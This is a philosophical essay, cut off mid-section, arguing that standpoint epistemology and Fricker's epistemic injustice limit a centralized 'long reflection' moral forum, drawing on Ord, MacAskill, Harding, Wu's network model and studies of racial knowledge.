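# Standpoint epistemology and epistemic injustice as limits on centralized moral inquiry

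## The single moral forum and the objection to it

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, works out what kind of future would be best before making any irreversible choice. The proposal comes from longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now, and its best-known proponents are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Standpoint epistemology, an older and largely separate body of work, holds that a person's place in relations of power affects what that person can know, and that people near the bottom can come to know things that people near the top miss. If that is right, an inquiry conducted in everyone's name, such as the long reflection, could regularly lose what its least powerful members know, and the people running it might never find out.

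### What the proponents say, and what they leave open

Ord set out the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second part of a three-part strategy. *What is existential security*, an Effective Altruism Forum post made up mostly of quotations from the book, lists the parts in order as reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security means that the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low.

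*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the subject, quotes the key passage, in which Ord's ultimate aim is "a final answer" to the question of which future is best for humanity. He then weakens this aim in stages. If moral questions have true answers, the final answer is the true one. If they don't, it is whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If disputes would remain even then, the aim becomes "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives". Ord suggests in a note that this might include deals that divide the galaxies between worldviews.

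Estimates of how long the reflection would take vary widely. *Long reflection*, the Forum's wiki entry, lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, tens of thousands of years from the philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill in 2018. A spread of four orders of magnitude suggests that nobody is estimating the running time of a particular procedure. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), describes "human civilisation" as doing the reflecting and lists how to implement it as an open question.

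MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) treats the long reflection as an ideal to approximate, and recommends a world that keeps experimenting with different cultures and political arrangements so that better norms can win out. His latest statement, *Viatopia* (2026), is looser still. Written for Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, it treats the long reflection as one candidate for a viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He provisionally suggests that it might help a society stay on track if it keeps many futures possible, its people are able and willing to reflect on their values, and its collective deliberations favour better arguments over time. It might also help to have decision procedures that let people realize what they value, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the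 whole arrangement. He leaves the concrete form to later essays.

Those essays have been slow to appear. Forethought's page *William MacAskill* lists articles up to June 2026, but none after January has "viatopia" in its title. The closest are "AGI and World Government" and "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion". From their titles, both seem to be about who governs the building of advanced AI, not who conducts the moral inquiry afterwards.

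The long reflection has an aim, a rough duration and a list of background conditions, but no membership rule, no procedure for setting the agenda, and no account of who may close a question. *Reading List Preview* asks who Ord means by "we". Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, but the post points out that most people alive during the Renaissance had no part in it, and asks whether they would have voted for its results. It also raises a subtler worry that people who have reflected for a very long time may come to believe that anyone who still disagrees hasn't reflected enough. Requiring reflectiveness could then exclude a great many people, even though it sounds like a neutral qualification.

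### What "centralized" can mean

An inquiry can be centralized in its agenda, its venue or its verdict, and it can be centralized in one of these ways but not another. A thousand village assemblies could share an agenda by each discussing the same list of questions, drawn up by somebody else. A permanent world congress could provide a single venue but publish opinions that bind nobody. States or churches that had each reasoned alone, on their own questions, could sign a treaty that bound them to one verdict, without ever having shared an agenda or a venue.

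Each kind of centralization exposes an inquiry to a different failure. With a single agenda, a question nobody thought to list never gets asked. With a single venue, every speaker is subject to the prejudices that prevail there. With a single binding verdict, a mistake affects everyone, and if the choice is irreversible, no dissenting community remains to show how an alternative might have turned out.

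Proponents need not accept all three. Ord's "final answer" leans towards a single verdict, but dividing up the galaxies would mean several futures under one settlement. MacAskill's list in *Viatopia* has deliberations in the plural and is compatible with many agendas. One reader goes further in the comments on the Forum's copy of the essay, *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim*, proposing that markets could serve as the viatopia, given competition policy and taxes on harmful side effects. The reader adds that humanity might deliberately maintain a variety of civilizations and let the better ones spread. A reply in the same thread points out that a market outcome can be efficient, in the economist's sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, while one person flourishes and 8 billion live in misery, so breaking up the forum is not enough.

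Some central authority is hard to remove, though, because somebody has to stop people from making irreversible choices before the reflection is done. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique of the relevant pages of *What We Owe the Future*, raises the concern that this restraint, by restricting physical progress, would damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Whoever wrote the restrictions would also first have to decide which choices count as irreversible, which is partly a moral question.

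In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, MacAskill also gave an argument for binding rules in their own right. Suppose a million people each care a little about some shared moral good and much more about themselves. None would pay for the good alone, but each might vote for a law that made everyone pay, since each dollar of their own would then bring a million dollars of spending. Without compulsion, people can back out at the last minute. MacAskill thinks this gives some reason to want a body that can make binding rules, "perhaps" by a vote of everyone, though he is unsure whether one would be necessary.

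### Standpoints, and two ways to wrong a knower

Standpoint theory began with Hegel's claim that the slave, through labour and struggle against the master, can reach a self-consciousness of his own. Later readers concluded that oppression is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx, Engels and then Georg Lukács applied this to class, arguing that workers have a better starting point than owners for understanding capitalism. In the 1970s and 1980s, feminist scholars extended the idea to gender. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock based her account on the work women do, much of it unpaid care. The philosopher Sandra Harding turned the idea into advice for researchers. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about African American women and the "controlling images", such as the faithful domestic servant, that shape how others see them and sometimes how they see themselves.

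Three claims recur in this literature, and Toole (2019), in *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression*, gives them names.

The situated knowledge thesis holds that, for some propositions, whether a person is in a position to know them depends on social facts about that person as well as on things like evidence and reliability. Social position can affect what evidence someone comes across, whether she recognizes it as evidence, and which claims she considers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* borrows an example from Terri Elliot, in which a person who walks up to a building sees the entrance, while a person who arrives in a wheelchair sees a flight of stairs with no ramp.

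The epistemic privilege thesis (or epistemic advantage thesis) adds that marginality can be an advantage. The usual explanation is that subordinate people have to understand the dominant group's world as well as their own to get by. For example, Māori had to learn English to survive colonization, while the colonizers had no comparable need to learn Māori. How far this advantage extends, and whether it covers morality at all, is disputed.

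The achievement thesis limits the other two. It holds that a standpoint is a critical understanding of social relations that a group works out, typically through political struggle. Everyone has a perspective, but being born a woman or a worker does not give someone a standpoint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics who accuse the theory of granting automatic privilege have overlooked this. The thesis also creates a difficulty for anyone designing a forum, because inviting individuals from a marginalized group does not guarantee that they bring a standpoint.

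In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced terms for what can go wrong once such people speak. Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who the speaker is. For example, a woman tells a mechanic that her brakes pull to the left, but he assumes that women know nothing about cars, so he doesn't check and misses a problem she described correctly.

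Hermeneutical injustice occurs when someone cannot understand or convey an important experience because people like her had no part in making the shared concepts. Toole gives an example from her own life. In her last year of high school, a recruiter from a historically Black college came to offer her a scholarship, met her, handed her a packet and left without going over the offer. She was hurt but could not say what had happened. Years later she learned the word "colorism", which means prejudice or preference among people of the same race based on skin colour, and concluded that the recruiter had probably reacted to her being a fairly light-skinned biracial woman. She then began to see colorism in magazine covers and film casting too. The novelist Alice Walker had defined the word in print in 1983, so the concept already existed, and better circulation could have brought it to Toole when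 she needed it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The objection to a single moral forum can now take a form that people can check:

1. People in marginalized positions hold some moral knowledge that others mostly lack.
2. A single forum discounts that knowledge, or lacks the concepts to take it in.
3. The forum cannot detect this loss from inside.
4. So the forum's convergence on a moral view is weak evidence that the view is true.

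The history of moral change offers some support for (1), from an unexpected source. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill write that societies moved away from discrimination, subjugation and cruelty because the wronged groups advocated for themselves, by persuasion, protest, strikes and organizing. This fits (1), but perhaps everyone already knew that the treatment was wrong, and the protests just made it harder to continue. A strike can work on an employer who learns nothing from it. Better evidence would be cases where outsiders with the same facts and no stake in the matter failed to see a wrong until members of the group explained it. (1) also requires a step from social knowledge to moral knowledge. The wheelchair user knows something about the building that others overlook, but (1) needs the further claim that she also knows better what the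 owner owes her. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some of those who might be wronged can't advocate for themselves. Chickens can't organize, engineers might design digital minds never to complain, and people who don't exist can't protest their nonexistence.

Evidence for (2) would come from studying real deliberations to see who is believed, whose points change the outcome, and whether a concept that one group uses daily makes it into the final text. This evidence has to be comparative, because prejudice in a big forum counts against centralization only if several smaller forums would do better, and a small forum can also be thoroughly prejudiced.

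The closest published work to (2) and (3) is by the philosopher Martin Böhnert. *Whose future?* (Böhnert, 2025) is about long-term governance, meaning policy for problems such as nuclear waste and the energy transition, where causes, remedies and effects lie far apart in time. It does not discuss the long reflection. Böhnert objects to how writers on long-term governance use the word "we". One article he cites repeatedly describes what "we" know, study, contemplate, cope with and may lose, as though "we" were a single agent. He argues that this "we" hides economic, cultural and legal differences and favours people whose picture of the future already matches the dominant one. He cites Lawrence Gross's question, asked about most Native Americans, of what happens to a society that has been through an apocalypse. Treating catastrophe as something still ahead leaves out people who have already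 been through it. The long reflection is open to the same objection, since it begins when "humanity" is safe, and someone has to decide whose safety counts.

Böhnert uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, as his working example. He cites critics who say it marginalizes Indigenous knowledge and often gives local communities only a symbolic role. This gives some support to (2), but he only summarizes the criticism and adds no data, and a body that assesses science is only roughly comparable to one that deliberates about ethics.

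Böhnert offers more support for (3). He draws on Ludwik Fleck, who argued in the first half of the twentieth century that scientific communities acquire a "thought style", a trained readiness to perceive certain things and treat certain judgments as obvious. To people inside it, rival ideas sound arbitrary, unconvincing or irrelevant. They don't feel they lose anything by excluding these ideas, because the ideas don't look like knowledge to them. Böhnert quotes Harding's question about people who share one conceptual framework: "how are these like-minded people supposed to reveal it?"

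Still, "cannot" is too strong, as Böhnert's own material shows. He treats Fleck as someone who came to see the constraints of his own thought style. He also notes that Harding denies that only marginalized groups can supply the outside view. A defensible version of (3) is that the forum cannot *reliably* detect the loss. Researchers could test this by collecting omissions that outsiders exposed and checking how often the institution's own reviews had already flagged them.

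Böhnert's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. He adapts eight conditions from the ecofeminist philosopher Karen Warren. Several are sensible for any forum, such as attending to context, giving diverse voices a central place and judging one's claims by how inclusive they are. But one condition gives a central place to values such as care, love and trust, and a forum that adopted it would have settled part of its question before discussion began. Another rejects the abstract "we" as meaningless or untenable. Taken strictly, that leaves nobody to ask about humanity's future. It is also hard to reconcile with Böhnert's own warning that long-term governance may miss critical risks, because without a "we" it is unclear for whom the risks are critical.

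That leaves the inference to (4). How strongly convergence supports a view depends on how much more likely the forum is to converge on it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a forum converges on a true view 80% of the time and on a false one 10% of the time, because people who know better usually object. Convergence is then eight times as likely if the view is true, and someone who started at even odds should end up about 89% confident. If the forum stops hearing those objectors and its rate of converging on false views rises to 60%, the same convergence should leave that person only about 57% confident, though participants would notice no difference. This drop depends on an assumption that the four lines leave out, which is that the lost knowledge is the kind that would have stopped the false verdict. If the lost testimony bears only on other matters, the forum's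 agreement on this one supports the view as strongly as before.

Moorhouse and MacAskill already accept something close to (4), for reasons unrelated to standpoints. In the Forethought essay they argue that shared values needn't be correct, because people conform under pressure. Their example is the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890 after the US government had pressed the church to give it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on the right view and then act on it, even with superintelligent advisers, and put more hope in trade between groups that still disagree.

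A bargain doesn't require anyone to treat agreement as evidence of truth, so (4) doesn't affect it. The problem is its effect on (1). Moorhouse and MacAskill say that trade could work if a meaningful fraction of people, weighted by their power, hold the right view. A group with knowledge but no power might persuade someone in an argument, but it has very little to offer in a trade.

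## Judging whether marginalized positions carry moral knowledge

Premise (1), that people in marginalized positions hold some moral knowledge that others mostly lack, would be false if they didn't have that knowledge, if everyone else had it too, or if what they know were about society and not about morality. Standpoint theorists mostly don't claim to settle this in advance. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021), which draws on their work, treats the knowledge advantage as context-dependent and testable.

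### Locations, standpoints and moral skill

In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) distinguishes two claims that writers on standpoints often conflate. The epistemic advantage thesis is that people in marginalized social locations tend to have more evidence about oppression, more reason to pay attention to it and better habits for noticing it. The epistemic privilege thesis, in Toole's narrower sense, is that a marginalized standpoint, once achieved, is more accurate than the dominant view. But if everyone's knowledge is situated, it is unclear who could neutrally judge which view is more accurate, a difficulty known as the bias paradox.

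Toole explains the advantage of a social location by borrowing from the philosophy of disagreement. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they have the same evidence and are equally good at reasoning from it, they are "epistemic peers", and neither has an obvious reason to trust her own answer over her friend's. According to Toole, a person could be better placed than a peer by having more evidence or by handling it better. A disabled resident, for instance, may have evidence about a city block that the non-disabled contractor redesigning it lacks.

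A standpoint takes more work. Toole compares consciousness-raising, in which people with similar experiences meet and work out what explains them, to the training of a doctor or a mechanic. A woman may notice sexism at her job for years before she sees how it affects whom her colleagues believe. On Toole's account, only marginalized people can get the advantages of their social location, and even they may not get them, but people who aren't marginalized can also reach the standpoint.

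All of this concerns knowledge of oppression. Premise (1) needs the much bolder claim that marginalized people have an advantage in moral knowledge overall, including on matters unrelated to systems of domination. Dular (2023) makes this claim in *Standpoint Moral Epistemology*, arguing that marginalized people are more likely to have better access to evidence and to be better at sorting morally relevant considerations from irrelevant ones, judging how much a consideration should weigh, and using the concepts that moral questions depend on.

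Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to drop patients who miss appointments. A patient without a car can inform that decision in four ways, none of which requires a theory of oppression. She knows that the last bus leaves before the clinic closes (evidence). She may also see that calling her "non-compliant" has no bearing on what the hospital owes her (sorting), know how much a lost day's pay matters to a family with no savings (weight), and doubt that she "agreed" to a policy when there was no other hospital (concepts).

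Dular supports the argument with real cases, which can show how the skills work but not how often marginalized people have more of them than anyone else. The argument also seems weaker for questions further from anyone's experience. Someone who has been poor probably knows better than a rich person what poverty does to a life. But neither has any obvious evidence about whether ten billion contented people would be better than one billion very happy ones, and the long reflection is supposed to settle such questions too.

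### An advantage that others could have

In 2023 the philosopher Lidal Dror argued that oppressed people tend to know more about the systems that oppress them, but only because they tend to have more of the relevant experiences and stronger motives to understand those systems. These advantages are contingent, since someone else could gain the experience or the motive in another way. Dror's main reason, quoted in Vanello's *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025), is that what makes oppression wrong lies mostly in "objective features about the ways in which people are treated", such as unequal treatment or restricted freedom, which outsiders can learn about. Dror allows an exception for some cases that depend on what an experience feels like, but otherwise he thinks that privileged people could know, and he blames them for not bothering to.

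If Dror is right, social location is a stand-in for other things. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post on a Cardiff University blog ("zetetic" means "relating to inquiry"), likewise allows that location can serve as a proxy for sources of advantage that nobody can observe directly. Someone who convenes a forum on prisons can ask who has been in prison instead of guessing from race or class. If she can't ask, or wouldn't get an honest answer, the proxy may be the best evidence she has.

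Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, reaches a similar conclusion about standpoints. Her target is what she calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, according to which people in dominant positions can never learn certain important things about oppression they don't suffer themselves. She shows that it follows from two claims which many standpoint theorists accept or seem to accept:

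1. Only people in a marginalized position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face strong limits on what they can know.

Tilton gives up the first claim. She argues that men can achieve feminist standpoints, and that white women and men can achieve Black feminist ones, if they put in the work. Her reason is partly political. In *Down Girl* (2018), a book about misogyny, the philosopher Kate Manne set out to explain what keeps all women in their place, but concentrated on straight white women because she thought her own privileged position would make her get the rest wrong. Tilton sees this apparent modesty as an excuse for ignorance.

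This changes the objection to a single moral forum. If privileged members could never learn what marginalized people know, the forum would lose that knowledge whenever privileged members decided the outcome, however carefully they listened. But if Tilton is right, they can learn it. Whether the forum loses the knowledge then depends on how much effort its members make, and people who gain from the present arrangement have little incentive to make any.

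Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, argue that some of marginalized people's moral knowledge consists partly in feeling, which limits how freely it can spread. They start from what the philosopher Alison Jaggar called "outlaw emotions", which clash with what people think they ought to feel. For example, a woman receives a sexist compliment, believes that she ought to be flattered, and feels uneasy. She can tell from her unease that something is wrong before she can say what. On a weak reading, such feelings are a quicker way to knowledge that a detached observer could also reach. Walter and Mossner defend a stronger reading, on which detached reasoning can't fully reach some of this knowledge, and dominant people can't get it even in principle.

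Vanello defends a middle position. He points out that a historian's account of the Holocaust cannot replace a survivor's testimony, even if the historian knows more about how it happened. Survivors understand what it is to live with having suffered that wrong and to make it part of their life story. Vanello denies that this gives them a privileged position overall. But he thinks their pain is part of what made the act so wrong, so survivors understand something about the wrong itself as well as about their own minds.

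How much this matters to a forum depends on what it has to decide. Its members can conclude that an act is wrong by relying on testimony that it caused lasting pain, even if they have never felt that pain. Testimony seems less adequate for ranking wrongs. Someone deciding whether a daily humiliation is worse than a halved income probably needs to know what the humiliation is like, and if Walter and Mossner are right, some of the people voting will never know this.

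Another obstacle is that people cannot always explain what they know. *Standpoint Know-How*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that some standpoint knowledge is a skill, such as the ability to recognize an insult. Someone may recognize harassment without being able to explain why it is harassment, just as a skilled doctor may be unable to explain why she thinks a tumour is benign. A forum that insists on stated reasons will therefore reject some good judgments. But a biopsy can check the doctor's judgment, and moral judgments have no comparable test. A forum could at least check whether several people who haven't conferred identify the same cases, though people can also share a mistake.

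### What happens when only one side listens

The philosopher Jingyi Wu has proposed a different source of advantage, which she explains in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an exchange on a philosophy blog. Nobody in her computer model has special experiences or skills. Members of one group do better simply because the other group ignores them.

The simulated people choose repeatedly between two options, such as two drugs. Everyone knows the old drug works half the time. The new one is in fact a little better, but they know only that it is either a little better or a little worse. Each person starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug, prescribes whichever drug looks better, and shares the results. Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the new drug works either 60% or 40% of the time, and a doctor is 70% confident that it is better. One success raises her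 confidence to 78%, and one failure lowers it to about 61%. Doctors learn nothing about the new drug from prescribing the old one, so if everybody's confidence drops below half, nobody tries the new drug again and the mistake becomes permanent.

Wu then has members of the dominant group update only on their own group's results, while members of the marginalized group update on everyone's. In some runs the marginalized group settles on the right answer while the dominant group stays with the old drug. The reverse can't last, because marginalized members would keep learning from the dominant group's results. The marginalized group therefore finds the truth more often. In the basic version, where everyone's results reach everyone else, it also finds it faster.

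A calculation much simpler than Wu's model illustrates the idea. Nine people each report on a yes-or-no question, and each report is independently right with probability 0.6. Five people belong to the dominant group and four to the marginalized group. Each person adopts the majority view among the reports they heed, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Who heeds whom | Dominant members are right | Marginalized members are right |
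|---|---|---|
| Dominant members heed only one another; marginalized members heed all nine | 68% | 73% |
| Everyone heeds all nine | 73% | 73% |
| Each group heeds only itself | 68% | 65% |

The marginalized members have no better judgment than the dominant members, but they have four more reports to go on, and they lose that advantage as soon as the dominant group listens to them. The example is therefore an argument against discounting people's reports, not against centralization itself. Splitting the nine members into two forums leaves both groups worse off than a single forum where everyone listens.

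That result depends on the reports being independent. If the five dominant members instead share a blind spot, they might always be right or wrong together, still with probability 0.6. Their five votes would then decide every outcome, and the majority of all nine would be right only 60% of the time. The four marginalized members would do better, at 65%, by ignoring them. In this case, a forum that listens to everyone and gives each an equal vote still loses what its minority knows, because it counts the dominant members' shared opinion five times.

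In Wu's full model, though not in the simple calculation, the marginalized group also finds the truth more often than people do in a community where everyone listens to everyone. A run of unlucky results can turn a fully connected community against the better drug all at once. When the dominant group doesn't hear all the bad results, some of its members keep prescribing the drug for longer, and the marginalized group can learn from what happens. This counts a little against centralization, since it suggests that an inquiry can settle too early if every member sees the same evidence at once. It isn't a reason to ignore anyone, because the community as a whole reaches the truth less often and more slowly when the dominant group ignores people. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, who replies to Wu in the same exchange, says that anyone designing a community should look for ways to get the benefit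 without the injustice.

Jeong (2024), writing about who takes part in science, distinguishes between the claim that a mixed group inquires better because its members think differently and the claim that subordination improves a person's capacity to inquire. Wu's model is closer to the first. No one in it is a better inquirer than anyone else, so it offers no support for Dular's four skills. Zollman adds that the model doesn't apply where the marginalized group can't access the dominant group's evidence, for instance because it is shut out of education. The model also assumes that inquirers can observe whether an option works, as doctors can with a drug. It isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a moral view.

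### What people know about racism

The most direct evidence about who knows what comes from work on racism in the United States. *The Marley Hypothesis* (2013), by the psychologists Jessica Nelson, Glenn Adams and Phia Salter, tested the idea that white Americans see less racism today than Black Americans do partly because they know less about past racism. White students at a Midwestern university and Black students at two historically Black universities answered surveys about history and about how much racism they saw in particular incidents and in the way society works.

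The history test used a signal detection method, which scores people on how well they tell true statements from false ones. Someone who believed every story of past racism would fail, because they would accept the false stories too. The White students were worse at telling fact from fiction, and they saw less racism of both kinds. The difference in knowledge statistically accounted "in part" for the difference in perception, as Lynch (2013) reported for the University of Kansas, where two of the psychologists worked.

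A 2019 replication addressed the worry that students at different universities learn different history by recruiting Black and White students at the same racially diverse university. The White students again knew less about past racism, which helped to explain why they were more willing to deny systemic racism.

These studies support part of premise (1). The marginalized group did better on the history questions, which have right answers. But the questions about present racism measured how much racism people perceived, not whether they were correct, so those answers show only that the groups' opinions differ. A survey taken at one time also cannot show that learning the history would change anyone's mind. Motive seems to matter too, since the original study found that the groups differed more over systemic racism among people whose racial identity mattered more to them. The history that the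 White students did not know was available in libraries, as one would expect on Dror's view, so a forum could fill the gap with a reading list.

### From social facts to moral ones

In *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values*, Haslanger (2023) distinguishes moral knowledge from knowledge of circumstances. She describes a common argument that oppressed people should be allowed to solve their own problems because they have knowledge of both kinds that others lack. Evidence about circumstances, such as the Marley studies, doesn't automatically support a claim about morality.

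Better factual knowledge sometimes does lead to better moral knowledge. If everyone already agrees that employers shouldn't discriminate by race, then whoever knows that an employer does so also knows that the employer is acting wrongly. People who have the facts wrong will misjudge the employer, and correcting their facts should be enough to correct their judgment. Much practical moral disagreement is probably like this. But in other disputes people agree about the facts and disagree about the principle, such as whether animals count or how much a present sacrifice should weigh against a distant benefit. For those disputes, premise (1) needs something like Dular's claims about sorting and weighing, which nobody has tested the way Nelson, Adams and Salter tested knowledge of history.

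In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asked how a society could learn that one of its moral beliefs was false. She argued that power distorts the moral reasoning of those who hold it, so argument among the powerful tends to defend what they already do. On her account, correction came through contention, in which enslaved people and their allies pressed moral claims in ways that slaveholders and the public couldn't easily ignore. Emancipation then served as what she calls an experiment in living. Defenders of slavery had predicted what free Black people would do, and after emancipation people could compare those predictions with what happened.

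If Anderson is right, moral views get some feedback from the world, which Wu's model seemed to need. But this feedback comes from trying things, so a forum that only deliberates wouldn't get it. The long reflection would allow only reversible trials.

The case is less clear as evidence that enslaved people had *moral* knowledge that others lacked. Most people in Britain owned no slaves, and many of them turned against slavery after learning what it was like from sources such as Olaudah Equiano's 1789 autobiography. This comes close to the kind of evidence premise (1) requires, but perhaps Equiano's readers already thought such cruelty was wrong and hadn't known about it. Quakers who had never been enslaved also came to condemn slavery early on, which fits Tilton's view that the knowledge can spread. A single historical case with so many causes can't settle which of these mattered most.

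### How oppression can damage knowledge

There is reason to doubt even that marginalized people know their own situation well, which the argument has assumed so far. In *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, Engelstad (2025) responds to the philosopher José Medina, who holds that privilege tends to make people arrogant, lazy and closed-minded about what they know, while oppression tends to make them humble, curious and open-minded. Engelstad thinks oppression also produces its own vices.

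Engelstad cites the psychologist John Jost, who reports that as many as 40 or 50% of people in disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show implicit bias against their own group and in favour of a more advantaged one. Examples include poor people favouring the rich, darker-skinned Chileans favouring lighter-skinned ones, and Black children in South Africa favouring White people. Implicit bias is weak evidence of what someone would say after thinking it over, so these figures don't show that half of every such group would defend its own treatment in a forum. But she also cites research in which a surprising number of people in marginalized groups openly endorse beliefs that justify the status quo.

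Engelstad offers several explanations. One is comfort. The philosopher Susan Brison has written that women who survive sexual assault often blame themselves, because this can hurt less than believing that anyone might attack them at any time. Another is risk, since people who challenge the status quo may lose the support of family and friends. A third is exhaustion, because people who are struggling to get by have little energy left to question the system. Engelstad also describes a vice she considers peculiar to marginalized people, "epistemic hopelessness", a name that suggests they have stopped expecting inquiry to help them.

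People with few options often come to want only what they can get, a closely related problem that philosophers and economists call "adaptive preferences." The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but under 3% of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows had probably learned to expect less, or not to complain, since they are unlikely to have been so much healthier. If a moral forum had asked them what they were owed, they might have said that nothing was wrong.

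This gives the people who run a forum a dangerous excuse to dismiss any answer they dislike as an adaptation. They would have better reason to call an answer an adaptation if they had independent evidence, such as a medical examination of the widows, or if people's answers changed once they learned of other options. They would also have to check privileged members in the same way, because rich people adapt to their circumstances too. A man who has always had servants may sincerely believe that his comforts are necessities.

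Someone the authorities kept out of school may understand her own treatment well and still lack the history, law or statistics to tell whether it is part of a pattern. She also can't combine her own evidence with everyone else's, as the marginalized group does in Wu's model. So the most marginalized people may know less, even about their own oppression, than people who are somewhat better off and can draw on both their own group's knowledge and the dominant group's.

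Engelstad argues, without concluding that Medina is wrong, that the virtues he describes become reliably available when people who share a situation work on it together. Her argument agrees with Toole's comparison between consciousness-raising and training. It also narrows premise (1), which is much more plausible for groups that have had the chance to organize than for individuals picked from a marginalized population. The widows in Sen's example were answering a health survey, which wouldn't have given them a chance to compare their experiences.

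## Setting the questions from marginalized lives

The widows in Sen's example also had no say in what the survey asked. A forum could choose its members well, listen to them carefully and still miss what they know, because they can answer only the questions on the agenda. Members of some European citizens' panels, for instance, could not choose their topics. Sandra Harding's "strong objectivity" is a proposal for preventing this when inquirers choose their questions.

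### Biases that everyone shares

In biology and the social sciences, researchers with open feminist commitments kept finding sexist assumptions in work that met the accepted standards of its field. Harding (1993) starts *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* by asking why, if those standards were sound, nobody had caught the assumptions earlier.

She answers that having several teams repeat an experiment tends to expose what one team's values added to the result, because teams with other values don't reproduce it. But an assumption that every team shares will affect every result in the same way, so repeating the experiment only makes the result look more solid.

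In a made-up example, a hundred people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Each has a personal bias, typically about 20 points up or down, and they all share an upward bias of 10 points. Averaging their estimates shrinks the error from the personal biases to about 2 points but doesn't reduce the shared bias, so their average is still near 110. Adding thousands more people with the same shared bias would only make everyone more confident in the wrong number.

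Philosophers of science traditionally separate the context of discovery, where people pick a problem, define its key concepts and think up hypotheses, from the context of justification, where they test those hypotheses. Harding objects that the rules of scientific method cover only the testing. In *The Bias Paradox*, Engqvist (2020) gives an example inspired by a real case. Two scientists want to know why rhesus monkeys mate more often when the females are ovulating. Karl assumes that the males initiate, and spends months trying to find out how they can tell when the females are ovulating. Josephine, who is fed up with how science has ignored females, asks whether the females initiate, and soon finds that they do. Karl's observations may have been flawless, but he was asking the wrong question.

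Harding's advice is to "start thought from marginalized lives". She says that these lives supply the problems and the research agendas, "not the solutions", though critics often take her to mean that marginalized people have the answers. A poor woman's situation, for example, may result from the decisions of officials she has never met. The person asking the questions doesn't have to be marginalized either. Hegel analyzed the master-slave relationship from the slave's standpoint, though he was not a slave. But Harding does want women to direct the agendas of the movements they belong to, so she isn't recommending that a planner simply imagine their lives and proceed without them.

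The other half of her method is "strong reflexivity", in which inquirers examine themselves as critically as they examine their subject, including why certain questions seem natural to them. Harding doesn't promise that this will make anyone neutral, and she expects later generations to find assumptions in the improved results too. If so, a forum hoping for Ord's "final answer" could never safely treat its list of questions as complete.

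### A procedure for drafting an agenda

Harding wrote mainly about research and did not design a moral forum. A procedure based on her reasoning might go like this:

1. For each draft question, the organizers write down whose lives it presupposes: who is supposed to act, who benefits, who does the work or pays, and who is missing.
2. They restate the question from the position of the people who bear its costs, together with people in that position.
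3. They publish their own assumptions and interests, and invite outsiders to criticize them.
4. They keep a public record of every question that somebody dropped, merged or reworded, with that person's name and reasons.

The first step is the weak point because organizers have to notice who is missing, and a shared bias can prevent that. The fourth step helps a little because people who find that their question has disappeared can complain, and researchers would learn from their complaints about some of the omissions they need to test premise (3). But the record won't include questions that nobody proposed.

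For the third step, Harding says that the most critical study of a community is possible only from the perspective of the people it has marginalized. That seems too strong, since a foreigner, a historian or a member of a rival elite can also spot a community's odd assumptions. Still, a domestic worker has seen how two kinds of household live, while most of her employers have seen only one. In a footnote, Harding adds that her approach needs a society with some movement between top and bottom, so that some marginalized people can observe those at the centre and get their attention. Poole, in *Feminist Epistemologies*, reports the philosopher Uma Narayan's warning that living in two worlds can leave a person at home in neither. Because of this risk, organizers should pay their critics properly.

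### The value of care work, asked twice

The planners of a forum might put the question "How should care work be valued in a rich future?" on its agenda. They would probably be asking how much care each person should receive when resources are plentiful and machines are capable, who should pay for it, and how much of it humans should do. These are sensible questions, and they lead to a discussion of cost, quality, the dignity of people who need care and the free time of their relatives.

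The draft presupposes a person who receives care and a society that pays for it, but the caregiver appears only as an expense. Harding, drawing on the sociologist Dorothy Smith, explains why planners might overlook her. Women who look after everyone's bodies and homes free men in ruling groups to concentrate on abstract matters. The better the women do this, the less it looks like work, so a planner who benefits from it has little reason to wonder how it gets done.

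The second step is to ask the question again, starting from the life of a woman who is paid to clean another family's house and mind its children. Her version might be "Who will have to do this work, why them, and will they be able to refuse?" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions related questions from women's experience, such as why so many women do low-paid care work and why people think it normal for a woman to work one shift outside the home and another inside it. Starting from her life raises several considerations that the planners' version left out.

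One question is what a care worker's wage measures. If her employer earns $60 an hour and pays her $15, each hour of care frees an hour of the employer's time and leaves the employer $45 better off. That gain depends on the worker having no better option. If everyone could earn $60 an hour, nobody would clean a stranger's bathroom for $15. Planners who use today's wage to estimate the value of care are therefore partly measuring her poverty, and if people can still buy human care cheaply in the future, it will be because some people are not rich.

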